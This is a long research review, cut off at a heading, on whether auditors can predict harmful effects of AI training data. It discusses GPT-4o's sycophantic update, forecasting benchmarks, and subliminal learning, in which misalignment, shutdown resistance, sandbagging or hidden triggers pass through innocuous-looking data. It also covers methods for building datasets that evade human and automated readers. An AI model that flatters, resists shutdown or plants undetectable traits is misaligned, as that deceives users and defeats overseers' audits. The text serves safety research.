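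In one scene, a mother tells her son not to wear ripped jeans to school. A teenager and a communication expert both thought the influence was clearly visible and the mother expressed her intention openly. They named five techniques between them, but only two appeared on both lists, and the teenager expected more serious consequences. The expert also thought the son was using a technique when he replied that everyone wears such jeans. One pair of readers proves little, but the example shows that people can agree influence is present and still disagree about how it works and how much harm it does. The researchers wrote at most 40 scenes without influence, so the dataset is better suited to comparing views of influence than to testing whether readers can recognise its absence.

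*CLAIM* (2025) used courtroom dialogues, in which intent is easier to infer because a reader usually knows which side a lawyer is on. Four researchers decided whether each dialogue was manipulative and, if it was, who was manipulating and with which techniques. They tested their agreement by labelling 100 dialogues independently. Any figure for agreement on the techniques covers only dialogues that annotators had judged manipulative, so it could be high even if they often disagreed about which dialogues were manipulative. An auditor of ordinary chatbot data would constantly have to decide whether a dialogue was manipulative, usually without knowing what either speaker wanted.

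### When praise is sycophantic

When a chatbot says "You're right, I made a mistake", it is being sycophantic if its first answer was correct, and honest if that answer was wrong. To tell which, an auditor needs the earlier conversation and the right answer. The auditor can check a sum or a date, but two sensible readers could disagree about whether a poem or a business plan deserves praise.

Another way to detect sycophancy is to compare what the chatbot tells users with different opinions. If it praises an investment plan to a man who likes it and criticises the same plan to a man who doubts it, at least one reply depends on the user's opinion rather than the plan. This works even when nobody knows whether the plan is good. But the auditor needs both conversations, and a dataset usually contains only one.

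Even if readers labeled every reply correctly, they might miss the data that makes a model sycophantic, as with OLMo 3's preference pairs. Human preferences can teach sycophancy more directly. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people who compared two chatbot answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Choosing the friendlier of two acceptable answers isn't a mistake, but thousands of such choices can teach a model to agree with users.

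In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and highly rated answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

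The weight of each signal matters. Suppose a frank answer and a flattering one each get a score out of 10 on two signals.

| | Main signal | User feedback | Combined, weighted 80% to 20% | Combined, weighted 60% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Training favours the frank answer with the first set of weights and the flattering one with the second, even though the answers and their ratings are the same. An auditor who read the feedback data might notice that users liked flattery, but could not tell from the data which answer the model would learn to give. Each thumbs-up might also accurately record what a user liked, in which case there would be no mislabelled examples to find.

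OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It reported no retraining test, and the other changes to the model may have contributed, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. The episode does show that people can miss sycophancy even in a finished model. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so a model that had learned to please people could be expected to do well in it.

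### What a written definition can fix

An auditor can deal with some of this disagreement by reporting it. Sap and colleagues suggest that researchers model how labels vary between readers instead of taking the usual majority vote. An audit could then report, for example, that a post would probably offend 60% of all readers but 90% of the people it describes. Hartmann and colleagues likewise want toxicity scores to reflect how much people agree. Such reports would help a developer whose product has a known audience. But the developer would still have to decide whose opinion counts, and the label would describe both the text and its readers.

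Narrower questions also improve agreement. The six judges who agreed only moderately on whether answers about violence were safe agreed closely on whether the chatbot had refused to answer (alpha 0.90). In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two language models used a fixed list of failures to rate 80 samples of model output on a scale from 1 to 5. The models gave the same rating as a person about 85% of the time and agreed with people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement elsewhere comes from vague questions.

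A narrow definition can exclude things its author would have wanted to include. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), giving one model a written definition of hate speech that did not mention immigrants caused it to stop recognising attacks on them. A classifier may also fail to follow the definition it is given. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two related models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard, the specialised safety model, often failed to flag insults and profanity that the policy explicitly defined as rude, while the general-purpose Llama 4 flagged them.

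High agreement can also hide errors that are concentrated in one part of the data. Yue studied whether comments become more toxic deeper in a conversation. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's, mainly because deeper replies contain the word "you" more often. Yue proved that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65. The remedy is to have people label a random sample and use their labels to correct the model's. In this case, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's result. An auditor could use the same approach to check whether a classifier makes more errors in one part of a dataset than another, provided that the human labels are a good standard.

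For sycophancy, an auditor could count only cases where a chatbot gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Most readers would probably agree on those once they knew the facts. But this definition would leave out most of what OpenAI described in GPT-4o, including how it encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It would also leave out the chatbot that tells a man to put all his savings into high-risk investments, because he never objected to its answer.

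## Can a dataset's effects be forecast before training?

If a dataset's effects lie in its text, a careful reader should be able to predict them before anyone trains a model on it. This is a harder test than labelling, because readers can agree that every answer in a dataset is sycophantic and still not know whether a model trained on it would also start to deceive people or resist being shut down. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which unexpectedly made the model more dishonest.

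In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues built the most direct test of forecasting, a benchmark of over 5,000 questions. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase a particular failure, such as sycophancy or power-seeking. The questions cover 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten of the datasets have the same fault in every answer, and six contain harmless questions and answers. The other sixteen are samples of UltraChat or of Dolci, the public data behind the OLMo 3 models, with flawed answers mixed in at rates from 0% to 50%.

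### How the benchmark counts an effect

Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, one of which is misaligned. The researchers ask a model every question 20 times before training and 20 times after, and record how often it picks the misaligned option. To remove ambiguous questions, they first tested each one on three leading models and discarded it if any model chose the misaligned option more than 20% of the time.

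To count, an increase must be statistically significant. With 200 questions, even a rise of half a percentage point can be, so the increase must also exceed a floor based on how much harmless training changes the same model:

floor = average change on harmless data + *K* × standard deviation of that change

Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and *K* is 2. The floor is then 2 points, so a rise of 3 points counts and a rise of 1.5 does not. Chen and colleagues chose *K* separately for each model so that at most 5% of results from held-out harmless datasets would exceed the floor. The result is yes or no, so a rise just above the floor counts the same as a rise of 50 points.

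They set aside the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and nine of the datasets for the final test. Each of the 426 test questions pairs one of these models with one of these datasets, so the forecaster has no earlier results for either. This imitates the situation of a developer who has trained weaker models and wants a forecast for a stronger one on new data. The correct answer was yes for 95 of the 426 questions.

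### Four signals in one formula

The researchers' own forecaster combines four numbers. The base rate is how often the failure mode increased across all the training runs on the weaker models. Coherence is a score from 0 to 100 for how consistently and deliberately the data pushes towards the failure in question. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigns this score after reading some of the examples and the report that GPT-5 writes after inspecting the dataset. Breadth is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. It is included because a dataset that strongly teaches one kind of bad behaviour tends to cause others, and breadth correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that increased. The last number, the target's prior tendency, is how often it picks the misaligned option before training.

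A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, turns these into a probability:

*z* = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate + 2.40 × breadth − 0.50 × coherence − 0.19 × prior tendency

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average, and the weights come from the results on weaker models. If all four signals are average, *z* is −1.97 and the probability is 12%. If breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation above average, *z* rises to −0.07 and the probability to 48%. If only the target's prior tendency is one standard deviation above average, the probability falls from 12% to 10%.

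The weights on coherence and prior tendency are unexpectedly negative. Coherence has a negative weight because it nearly duplicates breadth (correlation 0.97), so the formula uses it only as a small correction. Dropping it made the forecasts no worse. Prior tendency has a negative weight largely because the benchmark measures the rise from a model's starting rate, so if two models end up at the same rate, the one that started higher shows the smaller increase.

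### How well the forecasts did

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each forecaster ranked the cases. AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC that Paulo and colleagues reported for WildGuard, is the probability that a forecaster rates a random case where the failure increased above a random case where it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% and 30% to two cases where the failure increased, and 60%, 20% and 10% to three where it didn't. Pairing each increase with each non-increase gives six pairs. The forecaster orders all of them correctly except 30% and 60%, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

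| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model, asked about itself | 0.448 |
| Leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Open model fine-tuned on the benchmark's answers | 0.682 |
| Leading models, shown results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Four signals combined by the formula | 0.801 |

Leading models forecast poorly when they only read 100 examples and gave a probability. The target models did even worse at forecasting their own behaviour, but they were also weaker models than the other forecasters, so this doesn't show that models are especially bad at predicting themselves.

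Once it had the four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula (lower is better). Forecasting 22%, the true share of increases, for every case would have scored about 0.173, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

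The formula also uses language models to read the data, so reading alone can't explain why it did so much better than they did. Much of the improvement seems to come from knowing how common each failure is. A version that used only this base rate and the target's prior tendency, without the dataset, scored 0.736, higher than every model that read the data and forecast directly. But a failure's base rate is the same for every dataset, so it can't help an auditor choose between them. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within a single failure mode, the base rate alone scored exactly 0.5. The version without the dataset scored 0.700 and the full forecaster scored 0.792, so reading the data did improve the forecasts.

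The test's 426 questions provide less evidence than 426 independent questions would, because six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat and results for the same model or dataset tend to be correlated. The researchers give a range of 0.774 to 0.827 for the forecaster's AUROC, but this doesn't account for the correlation because they calculated it by resampling individual questions. When they repeated the whole procedure with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The forecaster was better than chance every time, but how much better depended on which models and datasets it had to predict.

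### How much depends on the dataset

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in outcomes is associated with the data and how much with the model. They coded each of the 2,336 results from the weaker models as 1 if the failure increased and 0 if it didn't. They first predicted each result from the average for its failure mode, then added information about the dataset, then about the model. Each one's share of the variation is the fraction of the total squared error that adding it removed.

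| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | 0.08 |
| Dataset | 0.33 |
| Model | 0.19 |
| Remainder | 0.40 |

The researchers conclude that the dataset "dominates model and failure-mode effects". Its share is the largest of the three, but the remainder is larger still. The remainder includes every case in which a dataset affected a model more or less than expected from the dataset's usual effect and the model's usual susceptibility, as well as noise in the yes-or-no labels. The researchers therefore treat 0.40 as an upper bound on how much depends on the particular pairing of dataset and model.

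Simulations suggest that asking the same trained models the same questions again would change about 2% of the labels, and this noise could account for roughly 0.1 of the 0.40. This estimate leaves out chance differences between training runs, which changed the result for three models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. Finding out how much of the remaining 0.3 comes from real pairings would require training the same models on the same data several times.

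The other shares are uncertain too. The researchers calculated the averages from the same results they used to measure the errors, so some of the improvement is luck. With 20 datasets and 16 failure modes, they fitted about 300 dataset averages to 2,336 results. Even if the outcomes had been coin tosses, the same method would have given datasets a share of about 0.13 and models about 0.08. The shares for datasets and models therefore probably include some variation that belongs in the remainder. The researchers also didn't train every pairing of model and dataset, so any overlap between the two was counted toward datasets, which they considered first.

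The choice of datasets affects the estimate more than any of these details. Of the 20 datasets used, seven had a fault in every answer and four were harmless by design. Datasets that differ this much are bound to explain much of the variation. A developer choosing between two reputable suppliers would probably be comparing more similar datasets, and the dataset would then explain less of the variation.

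The split gives each of the three views some support. The dataset's share of 0.33 and the forecaster's success on new data support the view that a reader can find much of the risk in the text. Stand-ins only have to rank datasets correctly, and general susceptibility (0.19) doesn't affect the ranking, so the relevant comparison for them is between the dataset's 0.33 and the share that depends on the pairing of dataset and model, which is at most 0.40. Susceptibility does matter to a developer who must accept or reject a dataset for a particular model. In that case the model is involved in up to 0.59 of the variation, which favours the view that harm depends on the target.

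The forecaster barely distinguishes between target models, so its success is not evidence that models respond alike. Three of its four signals are the same for every target. The fourth, prior tendency, has a small weight, and its effect is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for similarities between results from the same dataset. Chen and colleagues call their system "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator".

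### Reading compared with training a stand-in

Chen and colleagues trained weaker models on the same data, and the results helped predict those of the stronger models. Showing the weaker models' results to leading models raised AUROC from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first weaker model. The formula did better still, but its weights had been fitted to thousands of results, whereas the leading models had to interpret the weaker models' results unaided. Adding those results to the formula might improve it.

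Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared the two approaches more directly. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured how each of 23 other traits changed. Some changes were hard to guess. For example, training for cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers then checked how well various predictions ranked the changes.

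| Prediction based on | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model in a prompt to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | about 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecast for itself | 0.23 |

Stand-ins clearly predicted better than readers in this experiment, though two of the three models were versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which probably helped. The prompt requires access to the target but no training, and it predicted the effects of training far better than Claude did. But the auditor has to know which trait the data teaches before writing the prompt. That was easy here because each dataset demonstrated one named trait, and it would be harder with a mixed collection of conversations.

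Forecasting may become easier once a model has started training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a regular relationship across several model families between how thoroughly a model learns a behaviour on its training subject and how far that behaviour spreads to other subjects. The relationship held when the researchers trained the whole model, but training only the last three layers could teach the behaviour without the unsafe spread.

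### Using the forecasts to filter UltraChat

A forecast is more useful if it also helps the developer fix the data. Chen and colleagues built a filter that forecasts which failures a dataset will increase. It gives the forecast and its reasoning to a language model, which removes examples that show those failures. The filter repeats these steps until no forecast is above its normal level.

The researchers first gave the forecasts to a classifier and tested it on a mixture in which half of the examples were harmless, a quarter were sycophantic and a quarter showed sandbagging (deliberately doing poor work). The classifier caught 2% of the sandbagging without the forecasts, 9% when the researchers only reworded its instructions to be more neutral, and 21% with the forecasts.

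The more realistic test used 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had passed OpenAI's check for harmful fine-tuning data. The filter removed 244 of them. The table shows the increase in misaligned choices after training, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes, for three of the target models. The last column is a control in which the researchers removed 244 conversations at random.

| Target model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | Random removal |
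|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter lowered the increase for all three models, but random removal lowered it more for GPT-4.1. For Qwen3.5-4B, random removal doubled the increase. There is no obvious reason why removing a random quarter of a fairly harmless dataset would do that, so differences of a point or two may be largely chance. Training a fourth model, Qwen3.6-27B, caused almost no misalignment with or without the filter.

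The researchers then tested whether filtering the data improved the model's behaviour in conversation. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model talks to another at length and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A judge scored 1,500 conversations with each version of GPT-4.1 from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning. The average was 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference of 0.04 between the two trained versions could easily be chance. In shorter conversations, of up to 10 turns instead of 30, the filter showed no benefit.

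One explanation is that UltraChat contained little misalignment to remove. When the researchers replaced 10% of it with sycophantic business advice, the filter reduced the increase in misaligned choices by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron. But that advice flattered the user in nearly every answer, so this was closer to finding planted faults than to cleaning real data. Another possible explanation is that multiple-choice answers are a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, so it would have the same weakness.

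### What a short report can miss

The benchmark's datasets are small, at about 1,000 examples each, and Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5 typically reads 100 to 200 examples before writing its report. In a much larger dataset, a random sample of 200 would have only about an 18% chance of including a pattern that appears in one example in a thousand.

The forecaster also covers only failures that someone has listed. The breadth score might indicate a risk of others, since it reflects a dataset's strongest push towards any bad behaviour, but the researchers have not tested it on failure modes excluded from the formula's training. And because GPT-5 checks the answers for faults, it may find none when each answer is fine in its own setting. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes training sets of this kind, one of which raised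 the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, depending on the model.

### Reading the data through the target model

If readers miss effects because they don't know how the target will interpret the data, the target's own activations might reveal them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use them to imitate training. They feed each example to the untrained target, record the activations at the last token in every layer, and average them over the dataset. They then ask the model test questions while adding this average to its activations:

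new activations = usual activations + strength × dataset average

If the model names the panda as its favourite animal more often with the addition than without it, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect. For Qwen3-14B, the method took about seven and a half minutes, compared with 42 for fine-tuning.

They tested the method on data designed to pass on a preference without mentioning it. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected anything in this data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

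| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but doesn't indicate that the model would name Reagan almost every time, and the fourth is badly wrong. An auditor who checked only the direction would count three of the four as successes, but a developer deciding whether to use the Reagan data would also want to know the size of the effect.

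The size of each prediction also depends on the strength the researchers choose. A stronger addition generally exaggerates the effect until the model starts writing nonsense. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8. In one place they say they chose the strength that gave the best result, and in another they say they chose the highest strength at which the model still wrote coherently. An auditor could apply only the second rule before training.

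They also predicted the rate of unsafe answers after training on four other datasets. The method correctly predicted that all four would raise the rate, but it got the order wrong. It predicted that ordinary instructions unrelated to safety would cause the largest increase, but secure code did. For another set of instructions, subtracting the dataset's average from the activations raised the rate about as much as adding it did, so the increase may come partly from changing the activations at all, regardless of direction.

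### Forecasts from preference pairs

Preference data may be easier to forecast from, because each pair shows a model what to do and what to avoid. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, many corresponding to recognisable concepts such as refusing or using bold type. They grouped features that tend to occur together and measured how much more often each group appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones. A group that appears more in the preferred answers should become more common in the model's answers after training.

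They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² of 0.9) for patterns across the whole dataset, and 58% for patterns tied to a particular kind of prompt. Many of those kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, which gives the model little to learn from.

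These are much better results than anyone has had with supervised fine-tuning, but the task is easier in one respect, because the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself. They were mostly predicting whether the model would learn what the data taught on the same kinds of prompt. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, is a problem because behaviour spreads to other subjects. The researchers did check one prediction on independent tests. The features suggested that some pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and several models became more willing to answer harmful requests after training on the data.

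The method also found patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one group of pairs in which the preferred answer praises users for nonsensical theories of physics, and another in which it supplies links about sensitive topics. After training, the model praised such theories and invented web addresses. A third group rewarded stories in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish. The researchers had expected sycophancy to rise in general, but it stayed about the same on standard tests, so it would have been wrong to forecast general sycophancy from the physics examples.

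Goodfire's method uses features that describe how the target model represents the data before training. It takes an assumption to get from those features to what the target will learn, so Goodfire overstates the difference when it argues that its method measures this directly while a language model reading the data has to guess. In the validation test, the researchers added goblins to a small share of the training answers, and the trained model then brought up goblins in about half of its responses. The method found the cause, but a search for the word "goblin" would have found it too, so the test doesn't settle whether the method is better than having a language model read the data.

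Experiments on OLMo 3 7B offer a fairer comparison between text and activations. Researchers asked the model tens of thousands of questions that set one value against another, and ranked the values it favoured at each stage of training. Safety-related values rose in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference training, which fits what Bhalla and colleagues found. The researchers then tried to predict such shifts from the data, using either the model's activations or text embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning produced by a separate model. After training on buggy code, OLMo placed less weight on some safety-related values. The activations predicted this moderately well, but the embeddings didn't, apparently because the prompts looked like ordinary programming questions. Embeddings generally did better for supervised fine-tuning, and activations for preference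 training.

Comparing the two answers in a pair may not be enough to predict a dataset's effect. In the same experiments, OLMo became less safe after training on the part of HH-RLHF meant to teach harmlessness. The preferred answers in that part are safer than the rejected ones, so either reading them or comparing activations would lead an auditor to expect a safer model. But the preferred answers were still less safe than what OLMo would have written itself, and an auditor could have noticed this only by looking at OLMo's own answers.

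### Datasets built to surprise their readers

Ye and colleagues searched for data whose effects readers fail to predict. In one of their methods, a language model repeatedly edits the description of a dataset, and the search keeps the versions that best change a small model's behaviour while looking ordinary and giving automated readers no clue to the effect. The researchers kept 6,575 datasets of about 150 prompts and answers each, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm.

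They then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets, some more surprising than others. The researchers were right 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Models that were asked directly did poorly in *Alignment Forecasting*, but their task was different. Every dataset in this test had an effect, and the reader had to recognise which behaviour it affected. Chen and colleagues asked whether a given behaviour would increase by more than a threshold that depended on the model. A reader might know the direction of a dataset's effect on a behaviour without knowing whether the effect is large enough to pass that threshold.

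The search used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets also worked on models of other sizes and families. Training a small stand-in model could expose some effects that most human readers would miss, although different models learned most from different examples in the bad-advice experiments. Because the researchers were looking for such effects, the number of datasets they found doesn't indicate how common the effects are in ordinary data.

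## Can a dataset carry a trait that no reader can see?

The surprising datasets that Ye and colleagues built contained readable questions and answers, and a leading language model usually recognised their effects. A list of numbers gives a reader much less to work with. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a language model can acquire a liking for owls from lists of numbers written by a model that loves owls. They call it subliminal learning when a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection with the trait.

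### A liking for owls

The experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Researchers either train the teacher to have a trait or describe the trait in its system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. The teacher then continues lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers discard any reply that breaks a strict format and fine-tune the student on the rest. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, followed the same procedure and kept only lists of positive whole numbers below 1,000 with the same separator throughout, so the remaining answers contained no words.

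When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. These figures come from *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the version of the study that *Nature* published in April 2026. The teacher could also pass on its preference by writing code.

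Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still gave harmful answers. In another version, a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that looked aligned and reached the correct answer. The student again became misaligned, whereas students of aligned teachers did not. This version matters more to auditors than the owl experiment because developers commonly train models on text that other models wrote. An auditor who checked every example for accuracy and signs of misalignment would have found nothing wrong, because the researchers had already removed the examples that failed those checks.

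Students can also acquire traits more complicated than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students became better at counting letters, acquired a hidden response to a trigger, and developed a tendency to cheat at tasks they did as agents. The transfer of these traits depended heavily on the details of the set-up.

Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data by reading many examples themselves, asking language models to classify the data, and placing examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods worked reliably, but that could just mean the pattern was faint. For example, a teacher model that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and a clever enough reader could in principle notice.

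Hadley and Gultepe tested this possibility by adding random noise to a model's weights before copying it into a teacher and a student. The noise made the effect 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If the trait passed through meaningful associations, like the one between cats and nines, the noise should have blurred them and weakened the effect. They conclude that the trait passes largely through accidental links inside the model, which a reader could not guess from the meaning of the numbers. They tried only one kind of noise on two fairly small models, so the evidence is only suggestive.

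Accidental links would differ from model to model, which fits the finding that the trait usually failed to pass between unrelated models. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. The trait did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. An auditor who tests data on a stand-in model can therefore miss the trait. For example, an auditor who tested the GPT-4.1 nano numbers by training Qwen2.5 on them would have approved them for use on GPT-4.1 nano, which they do change.

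### Why matching numbers changes other behaviour

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and a student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The subject of the outputs makes no difference. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the step roughly as follows:

student's step = *η* *J*ᵀ*J* Δ

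Here Δ is the change in the teacher's weights that gave it the trait, *η* is the learning rate, and *J* is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. *J*Δ is the resulting change in the teacher's outputs, and multiplying it by *J*ᵀ gives the change in weights that would best help the student match the teacher's new outputs. The dot product of the student's step with Δ is *η* times the squared length of *J*Δ. A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever Δ changes the outputs.

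Suppose a model has two weights. The first affects only the numbers it writes, and the second affects both the numbers and its liking for owls. Training the teacher to love owls raises the second weight by 1, so Δ is (0, 1). If a certain number's score responds equally to both weights, *J* is (1, 1), and the teacher's score for that number goes up by 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's step is (0.1, 0.1). A change in either weight could have raised the score, so training raises both, and the student likes owls a little more. In an unrelated model, the weights that affect the number may have no effect on its liking for owls, in which case matching the number would not change its favourite animal.

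The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied the whole process in a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same weights and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still identified 55% of digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

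On 78% of steps, the student moved slightly in the direction that improves digit reading. The average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three outputs just as well. An effect too weak to notice on any one step can therefore produce most of an ability over a whole training run.

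A student can move towards its teacher overall without acquiring a particular trait. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students to match the teachers only on handwritten digits. A narrow conventional network picked up about 41% of the confusion, while two convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, picked up almost none. In the convolutional networks, learning the confusion barely changed how the teacher responded to digits, so the students had almost nothing to copy.

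The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment. The teacher there got its preference from a system prompt, so its weights were identical to the student's and Δ was zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this case through activations. They found that the prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, and that the student learns to shift its own in a similar direction. When they cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Cancelling the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference.

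This also helps to explain why preferences for some animals pass to students more readily than others. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues added each animal's direction to the activations of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, this never made the model name the animal, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers. An auditor with access to the model could therefore guess before training which preferences are likely to pass, but would first have to think of the animal to test.

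### One dataset, different outcomes

Even when teacher and student are the same model, the result depends on how the student is trained and tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B acquired a preference for cats best when the add-on's size, called its rank, was 8, and a preference for eagles best at rank 64. The effect faded when the rank was too low or too high, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

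The system prompt mattered even more. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen. The researchers trained students on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, using this prompt, a similar one identifying the model as ChatGPT, or no system prompt. They then tested each student under all three conditions. The table shows how often students trained at rank 32 named the wolf. The untrained model did so 8.9% of the time.

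| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student trained as ChatGPT named the wolf nearly every time when tested as ChatGPT but almost never when tested as Qwen. Someone who trained a copy of the target on this data but tested it with a different prompt would have concluded that the data was harmless. A deployed model might likewise show the trait only with the developer's prompt.

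Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a product of LoRA. This seems too strong, since Kitkana and Arora's digit network showed the effect without it, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the GPT models that show the effect most reliably. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found the effect in language models only with low-rank training like LoRA. Even then, it required an adaptive optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight. Plain gradient descent, the kind of step in the theorem, failed because a few very large gradients outweighed the small, consistent pull. The theorem therefore shows why a student can learn a hidden trait, but it poorly predicts which students will learn one.

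Results for Llama 3.1 8B conflict. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in the model, but Hadley and Gultepe's students named the target animal almost 100% of the time after training on numbers from a prompted teacher. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and different training settings, and nobody has established which difference matters.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers but left chosen numbers out of the loss, so the models read those numbers without learning to predict them. By choosing which numbers to leave out, they could change a model's favourite animal. The most effective numbers to leave out varied between models, and even between random seeds for the same model. The work is preliminary. Because the lists themselves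 carry no preference, an auditor who received them without the record of omitted numbers could not find one by any method.

### Searching for the teacher's prompt

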